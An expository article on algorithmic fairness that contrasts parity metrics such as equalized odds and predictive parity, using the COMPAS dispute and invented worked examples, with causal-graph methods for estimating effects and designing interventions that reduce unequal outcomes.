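# Causal graphs for reducing unequal outcomes: an alternative to parity-based fairness metrics

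## Parity metrics and causal graphs: the background

A parity metric measures an algorithm's fairness by comparing a rate, such as the rate of loan approvals or false alarms, between groups of people. A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow means that one variable may directly affect another. Research on fair algorithms has mostly used parity metrics. An analyst computes a rate for each group and, if the rates differ, adjusts the algorithm until they match. A smaller body of work uses causal graphs to estimate how a decision affects people and which action would make their outcomes less unequal.

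The algorithms in question make predictions. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020), a catalogue of the field's definitions, uses two standard cases. A court wants to know whether a person under arrest will commit a crime if a judge releases them before trial, and a bank wants to know whether an applicant will repay a loan. In both cases, software turns a person's record into a score, and an official acts on it, often by comparing it with a cutoff.

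### Three rates to compare

Write A for a person's group, D for the decision and Y for the outcome. In the court case, D = 1 means that the tool labels the person high risk, and Y = 1 means that the person goes on to reoffend. The simplest parity metric requires equal decision rates in groups a and b:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

The left side is the probability of a high-risk label among members of group a. Researchers call this condition demographic parity or statistical parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to it mainly because it leaves out the outcome Y. A lender could satisfy it by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as the approval rates are equal. If two groups repay at different rates, a perfect predictor would violate it.

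Hardt and his co-authors proposed equal error rates instead, under the name equalized odds:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A = b)

The upper line concerns the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labelled high risk. The lower line concerns the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool labelled low risk. A perfect predictor always satisfies both conditions because it makes no errors in any group.

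Equal predictive value, or predictive parity, reverses the order of conditioning. It starts from the people with a high-risk label and compares how many of them reoffended:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b)

Calibration extends the same idea from a single label to every value of the score. Derr and Williamson (2025) observe in *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning* that the best-known fairness notions are all statements of statistical independence and differ in what they hold fixed. Mitchell and colleagues link each choice to a point of view. Error rates suit the people being judged, who want the same treatment as others who behave as they do, while predictive values suit the official, who knows the label but not the outcome when deciding.

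### The COMPAS dispute

People holding those two views disagreed publicly in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with court records from the following two years. They treated any score above "low" (5 or more) as a prediction of reoffending, and any new arrest within two years as reoffending. Their counts cover 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants.

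| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that the tool was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS (later renamed equivant), replied that the predictive values are close to equal, and its *Response to ProPublica* rejects the charge of racial bias outright. ProPublica answered that predictive value matters to the judges who use the tool, but that the tool looks very different to defendants it wrongly classifies as future criminals.

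The data contained a processing error, but correcting it does not vindicate either side. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that the error raised the two-year reoffending rate in the dataset from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also distorts the predictive values, but it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, which were the rates in dispute.

### Why the metrics conflict

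Both parties' arithmetic was broadly right, and an invented example shows how both could be. Two groups have 1,000 people each, and 50% of group a and 20% of group b reoffend. In both groups, a tool has a predictive value of 75% and misses 40% of reoffenders.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 300 | 120 |
| Everyone labelled high risk | 400 | 160 |
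| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 100 | 40 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The tool correctly labels 60% of reoffenders as high-risk, which is 300 people in the first group and 120 in the second. They must make up 75% of the people labelled high-risk in each group, so the tool labels 400 and 160 people high-risk, of whom 100 and 40 are false positives. Dividing these by the 500 and 800 people who did not reoffend gives false positive rates of 20% and 5%, which follow necessarily from the other figures. The decision rates, meaning the share of each group labelled high-risk, also differ, at 40% and 16%.

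The same steps work with letters. In a group of N people with reoffending rate p, the tool correctly labels N × p × (1 − FNR) people as high risk, where FNR is the false negative rate. For each correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones, where PPV is the predictive value. Dividing the incorrect labels by the N × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to explain the COMPAS result:

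FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups share the same PPV and the same FNR but differ in p, their false positive rates must differ. In the example, p/(1 − p) is 1 for group a and 0.25 for group b, so group a's false positive rate is four times group b's.

Equalizing the false positive rates would either make the predictive values unequal or cause the tool to miss most of group a's reoffenders. If a court required a 20% false positive rate in both groups, group b would have 160 false positives. A predictive value of 75% would then require 480 correctly labelled reoffenders, but the group contains only 200. Lowering group a's rate to 5% is possible, but the tool would then produce 25 false positives and 75 correct labels, missing 85% of the group's reoffenders.

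By ProPublica's count, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the Broward County data reoffended. If both groups had the predictive value (61.4%) and false negative rate (37.4%) that ProPublica's counts yield for all defendants together, the identity implies that the false positive rate would be 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Most of the observed 21-point gap would therefore appear in any tool that matched COMPAS's overall performance and had equal predictive values and false negative rates across the two groups. Moving the cutoff does not help much either, since Chouldechova found a substantial imbalance at a cutoff of 7 as well as at 4.

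Mitchell and colleagues collect several theorems of this kind. Calibration and balanced errors can hold together only if the groups have equal outcome rates or the tool predicts perfectly. Equal decision rates and equalized odds can hold together only if outcome rates are equal or the score has no predictive value. Approximate versions of these criteria can sometimes hold together, and Benger and Ligett study the limits of relaxing both calibration and equalized odds in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*. But no tool design removes the conflict when outcome rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

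Picking one metric and enforcing it may leave people worse off, as Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) show in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*. They fitted diabetes risk models to survey data on 18,000 US patients and, based on earlier medical research, assumed that screening typically benefits patients whose risk exceeds 1.5%. About 76% of White patients and 93% of Asian patients exceed that threshold. To screen both groups at the same rate, a clinic would have to lower the threshold to about 1% for White patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. White patients with risks between 1% and 1.5% would then undergo tests whose burdens outweigh the benefits, while Asian patients with risks between 1.5% and 2.5% would miss tests that would help them. Equalising false negative rates would require almost the same thresholds, 0.9% and 2.5%, and cause the same harms.

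This argument depends on risk scores being accurate and on the harms and benefits of a decision being the same for everyone. Mitchell and colleagues note that a single cutoff is optimal only under such assumptions, and that the harm of a refusal can vary between people. Being denied a loan for education, for example, is likely to affect someone's life very differently from being denied a loan of similar size for a vacation home. Still, where the assumptions roughly hold, equalising a rate can leave people in every group worse off.

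Whether a gap in error rates hurts anyone also depends on how the label is used. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives a longer penalty to everyone labelled high risk. The difference in average penalty between two groups then equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in their labelling rates. If a COMPAS label added 100 days in jail, black defendants who never reoffended would serve an average of 21 more days than white defendants who never reoffended. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, and there the same gap in error rates would mean that black defendants get more of the help.

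### What a metric leaves out

Even if parity metrics never conflicted, they would still be limited because they use only the group, the prediction and the recorded outcome. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" and proved that two quite different situations can produce exactly the same data on all three.

Their proof can be restated as a lending example. In one world, group membership directly affects repayment, and 88% of one group repay compared with 12% of the other. Repayment behaviour then affects an applicant's financial record. The most accurate score combines this record with group membership, which looks like profiling. In the other world, group membership affects income, and income alone determines the chance of repayment, so the most accurate score is income. Hardt and colleagues chose the distributions so that the joint pattern of group, repayment and most accurate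 score is identical in the two worlds. Every parity metric therefore has the same value in both.

In the income world, a programme that raised the poorer group's income would close the repayment gap. In the record world, the number that looks like income is only the sum of a group marker and a record of past conduct, so altering it would change applicants' scores but not their repayment. A lender cannot tell these cases apart using only a metric computed from the three columns, so it has no basis for choosing an action.

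Real data has the same ambiguity. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) distinguishes three causal structures behind a biased dataset: groups may differ in how their features appear, in how common the outcome is, or in how people annotate it. The 51% and 39% in Broward County measure new arrests, and since police decide whom to arrest, the gap may reflect differences in offending, in policing, or in both. Better housing or drug treatment might reduce a gap in offending but would do little about a gap in policing.

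### Reading a causal graph

To choose between such explanations, one needs a way to write them down. Suppose a city is thinking of paying for a training course that some job applicants already take at their own expense. It wants to know how much the course would raise a person's chance of being hired. A small graph might look like this:

```
family wealth → course → skill → hired
family wealth → hired
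```

The arrows mean that wealthier families are more likely to send a member on the course, that the course affects skill, and that skill affects hiring. Wealth also affects hiring directly, perhaps through contacts. An arrow allows for an effect without fixing its size or sign. A missing arrow is a stronger claim because it rules out a direct effect. This graph has no arrow from "course" to "hired", so anyone who draws it is assuming that employers reward only the skill and ignore the certificate.

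Skill is a mediator here, a variable through which one variable affects another. Wealth is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them move together even if neither affects the other. The route course ← family wealth → hired is a back-door path because it starts with an arrow pointing into the course and reaches hiring through the common cause. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) uses the same structure for a familiar problem in economics, where socio-economic status affects both education and earnings, making the effect of one on the other harder to measure.

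A hypothetical example shows how much a back-door path can matter. Of 1,000 applicants, half come from wealthier families and half from poorer ones. Four hundred of the wealthier applicants and 100 of the poorer ones took the course. Employers hire 60% of the wealthier applicants who took the course and 50% of those who didn't. For poorer applicants, the rates are 30% and 20%.

Of the 500 people who took the course, 270 (54%) got a job, compared with 130 (26%) of the 500 who didn't take it. The raw difference is 28 percentage points. But the course raises the job rate by only 10 points within both the wealthy half and the less wealthy half. The other 18 points arise because most people who took the course were already wealthy.

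Judea Pearl's do-operator marks the distinction. P(hired | course) is the hiring rate among people who took the course, 54%. P(hired | do(course)) is the rate that would result if someone put every applicant through it. On the graph, the do-operator corresponds to deleting every arrow that points into "course", because wealth no longer affects who attends, and keeping all the other arrows. Keeping them assumes modularity, meaning that one mechanism in the graph can be changed while the others stay as they are. Modularity would fail if hiring managers grew less impressed by the course once everyone had taken it.

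In this example the calculation under do(course) takes the hiring rate with the course in each half and weights it by that half's share of all applicants:

P(hired | do(course)) = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45%

Without the course, the same weighting gives 35%. Statisticians call this procedure adjusting, or controlling, for wealth. A randomised trial estimates the same effect by letting a coin toss decide who attends, so wealth no longer influences attendance and the graph has no arrow from wealth to attendance.

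Potential outcomes express the idea for a single person. Each applicant has two potential outcomes, which are whether they would get the job with the course and whether they would get it without. The difference between them is the effect of the course on that applicant. Nobody observes both, because each applicant either takes the course or doesn't, so researchers estimate averages over groups. In the court case, the defendant has one potential outcome if the judge releases them and another if the judge detains them. Mitchell and colleagues point out that risk tools usually predict the outcome under one decision and treat the outcome under the other as known.

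### When adjusting helps and when it harms

Adjusting for wealth removed the error, but the graph shows why adjusting for every variable on file would be a mistake. Under Pearl's back-door criterion, a set of variables is safe to adjust for if it contains nothing that the cause affects, directly or indirectly, and blocks every back-door path between the cause and the outcome. *Double Machine Learning and Automated Confounder Selection* (2021) describes a mechanical way to check the second condition, which is to erase all arrows that leave the cause and see whether any open path to the outcome remains.

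If the arrows run through a variable m (x → m → y) or out of it (x ← m → y), the route is open, and association passes along it until one conditions on m. If two arrows meet at m (x → m ← y), m is a collider. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that a collider blocks the route by default, and that conditioning on the collider, or on anything it affects, opens the route.

An analyst who compared applicants of equal wealth and equal skill, the mediator, would find that the course made no difference, because in this graph it works only through skill. The analyst would miss the 10-point effect, and the city might cancel a useful programme.

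Selecting on a collider can make a helpful factor look harmful. Ignoring wealth, suppose the employer interviews anyone who has taken the course, brought a referral, or both. Half of applicants have each, and the two are unrelated among applicants. Interviewers make offers to 30% of candidates with only the course, 50% of those with only a referral and 60% of those with both, so the course adds 10 points for a candidate with a referral. Among all interviewees, those with the course are an even mix of people with and without referrals, and 45% of them get offers. Those without the course must all have had a referral to be interviewed, and 50% of them get offers, so the course appears to reduce a candidate's chances by 5 points.

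The data in this example contained only interviewees, which has the same effect as holding the collider fixed, even though no one explicitly controlled for it. This is selection bias, a distortion that arises when the variables under study partly determine who enters the data. Here, a record of referrals would correct the comparison among interviewees, because holding the referral fixed closes the path that selection opened.

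The distortion can be large in regression too. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, gives an example in which one variable has a true effect of 0.20 on another. A regression without the collider recovers this effect, but adding the collider changes the estimate to −0.19. The primer calls this an extreme case, but nothing in the second regression's output would warn a reader that the direction of the effect is wrong.

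Adjusting for a variable fixed before the treatment can introduce bias, although a common rule of thumb treats all such variables as safe to include. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) goes through seventeen small graphs, several of which are counterexamples to that rule. In one, an unrecorded cause affects both the treatment and a prior variable, while another unrecorded cause affects both that prior variable and the outcome. The treatment could be a course, the outcome getting a job, and the prior variable attendance at a careers fair. Ambition leads people to both the fair and the course, and family contacts lead them to both the fair and a job. Adjusting for attendance then creates a bias that was not there before, even though the fair precedes the course and attendance correlates with both the course and the job. This is called M-bias, after the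 shape of the graph.

Other cases in their list are less dramatic but useful to an analyst:

- A variable that affects only the outcome, such as how lenient the interviewer is, leaves the bias unchanged and usually makes the estimate more precise.
- A variable that affects only the treatment, such as distance to the training centre, can amplify whatever bias an unrecorded confounder has already caused.
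- A variable that is not a common cause may still be worth including. If wealth affects attendance only through the neighbourhood a family lives in, adjusting for neighbourhood blocks the back-door path even when nobody recorded wealth.

Race involves all of these structures. In Mitchell and colleagues' hiring graph, race affects the hiring decision both directly and through education. A back-door path also links race to hiring, because a historical process shaped both race and the socio-economic status a person is born into, and that status affects hiring. Causal definitions of fairness restrict only the paths that lead out of race. The measured gap in hiring reflects all three paths, so a firm could satisfy such a definition and still show a large disparity.

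### What the arrows rest on

Unlike a table of data, a graph shows the analyst's assumptions, including those expressed by missing arrows, so that critics can examine them. It also lets the analyst test for identification, which means checking whether the effect in question can be computed from the available data if the assumptions are true. In the hiring example, it can be if the city has recorded wealth. Without that record, the analyst cannot adjust for wealth.

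A set of control variables can look plausible and still fail this test. *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* (2012) gives a somewhat broader condition than the back-door criterion and proves that it is exact. If a set of variables fails the condition, adjusting for that set gives the wrong effect in some model with the same graph. *Adjustment Criteria in Causal Diagrams* (2012) notes that all such criteria assume the causal relations, drawn as arrows in the graph, are already known.

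Data can sometimes refute a graph. The hiring graph implies that, among applicants of equal wealth and equal skill, those with the course get hired no more often than those without. If they get hired more often, the graph is missing an arrow. But passing such checks does not prove a graph right, because different graphs can imply the same set of independences. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) states that, under two standard assumptions, the independences in the data narrow the graph down only to a class of equivalent graphs. One of those assumptions, faithfulness, rules out independences that arise from a numerical coincidence. The two lending worlds of Hardt and colleagues are not equivalent in this sense, and they match only because their numbers violate faithfulness.

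Equivalence matters for policy because graphs in the same class can yield different effects. Reversing one arrow in the hiring graph, so that the course affects wealth, leaves every independence unchanged. Wealth is then a mediator, there is no back-door path to block, and the effect of the course is the full 28 points instead of 10. The reversed arrow makes no sense if "family wealth" means the parents' wealth during childhood, since the course came later, but it is plausible if the term means the household's savings on the day of the application. Knowing when and how wealth was measured would settle the matter, but the hiring figures don't include that information.

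An unrecorded confounder is even harder to detect. If the city's file had no wealth column, it would still show the 28-point difference, but nothing in the other columns would indicate that 18 of those points come from wealth.

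## Two uses of a causal graph: defining fairness and choosing what to do

An analyst who has drawn a causal graph can do two quite different things with it. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, imagine a college whose admissions follow this graph:

```
race → opportunity → preparation → test score → admission
opportunity → test score
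race → admission
preparation → graduation
admission → graduation
```

"Opportunity" means the education open to an applicant before college. The admissions committee sees only race and test score.

One use of the graph is to write a rule for the committee, such as that race must not affect admission, or must not affect it through certain arrows. The other is to work out what would change the outcome. For example, a county could pay for tutoring years before students apply, to improve their preparation, and the graph would help an analyst estimate how many more would graduate.

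Mitchell and colleagues distinguish these two uses at the end of their review of causal definitions of fairness. Those definitions focus on compensating for causal influences when a decision is made. The same reasoning can instead help people design interventions, often earlier, that reduce disparities and improve outcomes overall. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend using causal methods to estimate how the decisions themselves affect people.

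Defining fairness and choosing what to do involve different parts of the causal graph. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a standard setting in which the decision-maker builds only the mechanism that turns a person's recorded features into a prediction, and all the other mechanisms already exist in the world. A causal definition of fairness constrains the mechanism the decision-maker builds, while an intervention such as tutoring changes one of the others.

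### Three causal definitions

The best-known definition comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. They call a decision fair to a person if it would be the same in a world where that person belonged to a different group. Write X for a person's recorded features, including their group, and D(a') for the decision they would get if their group were a' and everything that group membership affects had changed accordingly. In the version that Nilforoshan and colleagues use, counterfactual fairness requires

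E[D(a') | X] = E[D | X]

Under this definition of fairness, among applicants of the same race with the same test score, the college must admit the same share as it would if their race were different. The definition assumes that "if their race were different" has a clear meaning, which researchers dispute.

For this calculation, the analyst infers a person's unrecorded traits from their record, changes the person's group, and recomputes everything downstream of it in the graph. Kusner and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents.

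Suppose a driver's taste for red equals their aggression, plus 2 if they belong to that race. A driver of that race with a taste of 3 has an aggression of 1, and would have had a taste of 1 in the other group. An insurer that charged $100 per point of taste would bill this driver $300 instead of $100, which violates the definition. Charging $100 per point of aggression satisfies it. But the insurer needs to know the driver's race to work out their aggression, because a taste of 3 in the other group would mean an aggression of 3. Deleting race from the file would therefore make the pricing unfair under this definition.

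A weaker definition, no direct effect, lets group membership influence the decision through a mediator such as education. Write M(a) for the education a person would have as a member of group a, and D(a', M(a)) for the decision if their group were a' but their education stayed at M(a). For every applicant, the definition requires

D(a) = D(a', M(a))

An employer could satisfy it and still reject most applicants from a group with worse schools.

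Path-specific fairness lets the analyst choose a set of forbidden paths, Π:

E[D_Π(a') | W] = E[D | W]

Here D_Π(a') is the decision when a change of race affects it only through the forbidden paths, and W is the set of features on which people must match to be compared. The admissions committee might accept the influence of race through preparation but object to the path race → opportunity → test score → admission, which could reflect test coaching or cultural bias in the test. To check that path, the analyst recomputes the test score with the changed opportunity and the applicant's actual preparation, and sees whether the chance of admission changes. If Π contains every path from race to admission and W is all of X, the condition becomes counterfactual fairness.

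### The case for judging each path

The best argument for these definitions, from Mitchell and colleagues, is that they make value judgments explicit. Two people may agree on the size of a gap but disagree about what is wrong with it, and a graph lets them point to the arrows they object to. In the method from *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, a domain expert marks each path as fair or unfair, and the fairest model is the one that would classify best if the unfair paths did not exist.

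Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, uses a causal graph to separate two ways group membership can affect an answer to an exam question. It may affect the ability the question is meant to measure, or it may affect the answer directly, as when the wording is less familiar to one group. Only the direct effect makes the question unfair, and comparing the groups' answers mixes the two effects. Suk adds that the method works only if the graph is accurate and someone can justify which paths are treated as fair.

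The law makes similar distinctions. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, an employer may be able to defend using a variable that correlates with a protected attribute by showing that the business needs it. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, therefore calculate how much accuracy is lost by blocking each path. In their simplest model, group membership adds an amount α directly to the outcome. Blocking that path shrinks the gap in predictions by α and raises the mean squared error by α²/2, so removing a gap twice as large raises the error by four times as much. On real datasets, they almost always found a trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

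### What the definitions do to admissions

Nilforoshan and colleagues asked what would happen if the college adopted such definitions as policy. They divided the definitions into two families. One, which includes the three above, limits the effect of group membership on decisions. The other compares decisions with potential outcomes. Y(1) is whether an applicant would graduate if admitted, and Y(0) is whether they would graduate, perhaps from another college, if rejected.

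- Counterfactual equalized odds requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not.
- Principal fairness requires equal rates among applicants who match on both Y(1) and Y(0). A conditional version also matches them on other features.
- Counterfactual predictive parity looks at rejected applicants and requires that the same share of each group would have graduated if admitted.

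The college can admit only a fixed share of applicants. The value of admitting someone with features x is

u(x) = P(Y(1) = 1 | X = x) + λ × (1 if the applicant belongs to the target group, otherwise 0)

where λ, which is zero or more, is the weight on diversity. The researchers simulated 100,000 applicants. The target group had fewer opportunities on average, and so weaker preparation and lower scores. With λ set to 1/4, they computed the best policy that each definition allows. In every case, another policy with the same number of places would have produced both more graduates and more students from the target group.

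They then proved more generally that, for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, conditional principal fairness or path-specific fairness is "strongly Pareto dominated". This means that some other feasible policy is better for every value of λ.

The reason is easiest to see for counterfactual equalized odds. However much weight people put on diversity, they rank the applicants within a group in the same order, so an efficient policy admits each group from the top down to a cutoff. With two groups, the number of places and the requirement of equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate determine both cutoffs. The admission rates among applicants who would not graduate then match only by coincidence.

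Counterfactual predictive parity is less demanding, and an efficient policy can sometimes satisfy it. But Nilforoshan and colleagues show that it also leads to dominated policies in a common case, where the target group has a lower average chance of graduating and both groups' chances follow beta distributions of a similar form.

Path-specific fairness can even force the college to admit students by lottery. Suppose the highest admission chance for any applicant is 90%, and applicants from group a with a certain score have that chance. The definition requires their chance to equal the average chance they would have had in group b, taken over all the scores they might have had there. Since no chance exceeds 90%, the average can be 90% only if every one of those scores carries a 90% chance. If those scores include every score in group b, everyone in group b has a 90% chance. Applying the same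 comparison to the rest of group a gives them a 90% chance too. All applicants must therefore have the same chance, and the number of places determines that chance.

In an invented example, a college has 400 places and 1,000 applicants, 500 from each group. Strong applicants have an 80% chance of graduating if admitted, and weak ones 40%. Group a has 300 strong applicants and the target group has 200. A lottery would admit about 200 people from each group and produce 240 graduates. If the college instead took 190 strong applicants from group a, all 200 strong applicants from the target group and 10 of its weak ones, it would produce 316 graduates and admit 10 more students from the target group than the lottery would.

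### Assumptions and replies

The theorem on dominated policies compares people who differ only in how much they value diversity. They agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group. Someone who thinks that letting race affect a decision wrongs the applicant, whatever the results, does not hold such preferences, so the theorem gives them no reason to change their mind. The proof also assumes that applicants' value to the college varies smoothly instead of bunching at a few levels. The model leaves out peer effects, such as a diverse class helping its members to graduate.

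The lottery result also requires that the definition compare applicants on everything the committee sees and that, for any two scores, some applicants with one would have had the other if their race had been different. If a change of race moved everyone's score by the same amount, the college could satisfy the definition by setting the two groups' cutoffs that far apart. The insurance example has such a shift, since membership adds exactly 2 to everyone's taste for red. The theorem on dominated policies also excludes exact shifts, because for path-specific fairness it assumes that an applicant's value in one world does not determine their value in the other. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect exact shifts to be rare, since race probably affects different people's scores in different ways. Adding a feature that race does not affect, such as age, also avoids the lottery, but the college could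 then select on age alone.

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) is the closest thing to a reply, although it does not mention these theorems. Silva, one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, describes the definition as a filter on the information that enters a prediction. The definition does not allocate places, and Silva writes that people who expect it to guarantee Pareto optimality "have seriously misunderstood it". Once a college has its predictions, it can pursue other aims, such as a minimum intake of students from a certain background.

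In this reply, Silva concedes that the definition is not an admissions policy. The original paper, however, presented it as a test of decisions, and Silva admits that its abstract used "decision" and "prediction" interchangeably. Silva's stronger argument is that a business owner who faces prejudice in the community may really be more likely to default, and a lender that refuses the loan because of an accurate forecast adds to the harm that prejudice already does. Silva suggests that governments or charities could bear part of the risk on such loans. Sharing the risk is an intervention, and its merit depends on how it would affect the owners.

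### The value judgment moves to the goal

Nilforoshan and colleagues' theorems show what happens when someone adds an equality constraint to the problem of choosing a policy. They don't count against using graphs to estimate effects. Even without the constraint, the college needs to know each applicant's chance of graduating if admitted, which is a causal quantity. The researchers conclude that choosing policies by their expected outcomes "inherently demands causal reasoning", though they warn that estimating effects and finding out what people want are both hard in practice. A sound estimate of tutoring's effect would be useful whichever definition of fairness the college adopted.

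But the college can't decide what to do from an estimate alone. Someone also has to decide that graduation is the outcome that matters and set λ. Suk similarly argues that defining equity as the reduction of outcome gaps is itself a value commitment.

Choosing a goal can also reintroduce judgments about particular paths. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, imagine clinicians who can operate on only half of their cancer patients. Surgery raises the chance of surviving two years by w/3, where w is the severity of illness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gain at each severity is the same for men and women. To save the most lives, the clinicians operate on everyone whose severity is above 1/2. Because the men tend to be more severely ill, 75% of them have surgery, compared with 25% of the women.

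This policy satisfies what Plečko and Bareinboim call benefit fairness, under which patients with the same expected benefit have the same chance of treatment whatever their sex. They prove that one of the best policies always satisfies this condition, so requiring it does not reduce the number of lives saved. The policy does violate principal fairness, since seven-eighths of the men whom surgery would save receive it, compared with only half of such women. But the clinicians cannot identify those patients in advance, because they know only the severity of each illness.

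Now suppose that women gained less from surgery because hospitals gave them worse aftercare. Ranking patients by benefit would then deny women surgery because of the poor aftercare. Plečko and Bareinboim let the decision-maker decide which causal paths to the benefit are discriminatory, and offer a method for removing the influence of those paths. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) goes further and traces some unfairness to the goal itself, with an example in which every counterfactually fair policy still seems intuitively unfair.

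### Detecting, predicting and deciding

Recent work separates these questions more clearly. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* and *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (Plečko, 2026) both list three tasks: measuring bias in existing outcomes or decisions, making fair predictions, and designing fair policies for real-world use. The list goes back at least to *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022).

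Plečko's study is an example of measurement. It compares how long patients of different races survive after entering intensive care, and splits the gap at each point in time into three parts: one that runs directly from race to survival, one that runs through diagnosis and severity on admission, and one that comes from associated factors such as age and socio-economic status. If a large share ran through severity, that would suggest looking at care before admission, but a hospital would still need to estimate the effect of any particular change to that care.

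An accurate prediction can also lead to a bad policy. *Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives the example of a company that has been hiring 49% of female applicants and 51% of male ones. If sex is the only feature available, the most accurate score is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. With a cutoff of 0.5, the company then hires all the men and none of the women, and the gap in hiring rates grows from 2 percentage points to 100.

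Work on policies also distinguishes the fairness of actions from the fairness of their results. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, call these action fairness and outcome fairness. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) calls the second value fairness. Bian and colleagues say that most earlier work on policies concerns actions, but according to the 2025 paper, most of it concerns outcomes. In data from a government training programme, Bian and colleagues found that one demographic group was nearly 20% less likely than another to secure an internship. Equal admission to such a programme does not guarantee equal results, because some people lack transport or have children to look after.

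The two aims can conflict even when everyone benefits from a programme. Suppose a course raises the employment rate from 40% to 70% in group a and from 30% to 60% in group b. Offering it to the same share of each group always leaves a gap of 10 points. A city could close the gap by training everyone in group b and two-thirds of group a, which would put both groups at 60%. But if the city could afford to train everyone, closing the gap this way would leave group a's employment rate 10 points lower than it could be, without raising group b's.

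## Choosing the question: who is at risk, or what would lower the risk

A court that wants fewer people to miss their hearings can ask who is likely to miss one or what would help more people attend. Patterns in past records may be enough to predict who will miss a hearing. To find out what would help, the court has to estimate how an action, such as sending a text message or offering a lift to the courthouse, would affect attendance, and it may never have tried that action.

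Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, argue that most research on fair algorithms neglects the causes of unequal outcomes. They compare parity metrics to a style of political philosophy in which philosophers describe a perfectly just world and treat every departure from it as something to remove. But closing a gap without regard to its causes may do nothing or make matters worse, and no one can tell from the size of the gap who ought to act.

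Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues had already made a related argument about criminal justice in *Interventions over Predictions* (2018). The debate over COMPAS and similar tools was about accuracy and bias, but they thought it should have been about the tools' purpose. Their argument starts with the tools' history.

### Four generations of risk tools

| Generation | Began | What the assessor used | Main purpose |
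|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1920s | A professional's clinical evaluation | Choosing treatment |
| Second | 1970s | Age, criminal history and other fixed facts, weighted by regression | Predicting reoffending |
| Third | 1980s | Fixed facts plus changeable ones, such as work and drug use | Predicting, and choosing treatment |
| Fourth | 1990s | All of these plus traits such as self-esteem and psychological disorders | Fitting treatment to the person |

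By the 1970s, critics considered clinical evaluations subjective and inaccurate, and many officials had stopped believing that rehabilitation worked. Developers could use regression, which finds the weights that best predict an outcome from a set of variables, to pick factors without knowing why they mattered. Age and past convictions predict well, but no programme can change them. A judge could therefore learn from a high score that releasing someone was risky, but not what would make release safer. Barabas and colleagues add that imprisonment can itself raise the risk of reoffending by weakening family ties and causing people to lose their jobs.

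Later developers added factors that a programme could change, which they called criminogenic needs. In the resulting approach, known as risk-need-responsivity, officials give the most help to those with the highest risk, direct it at changeable factors and adapt it to each person. *Fetal alcohol spectrum disorder and Risk-Need-Responsivity Model*, a guide for professionals, describes this approach as widely considered the leading model of supervision for correctional agencies around the world.

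Barabas and colleagues object that the tools kept the same statistical methods when their purpose changed. Developers still used regression to decide which needs to include, although a variable's weight in a regression reflects how well it predicts reoffending and may not show what would happen if someone changed it. They see machine learning as mostly extending the same method to more variables and more complicated patterns.

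### What a regression weight can miss

One problem is that a tool usually applies the same weights to everyone. Barabas and colleagues cite research which found that the factors in the LSI-R, a widely used tool, mostly reflected the lives of male offenders and neglected common routes into crime for women, including childhood sexual abuse and addiction. A factor that matters a lot to a small group may add little to a tool's overall accuracy, so a developer who selects factors for accuracy can drop it.

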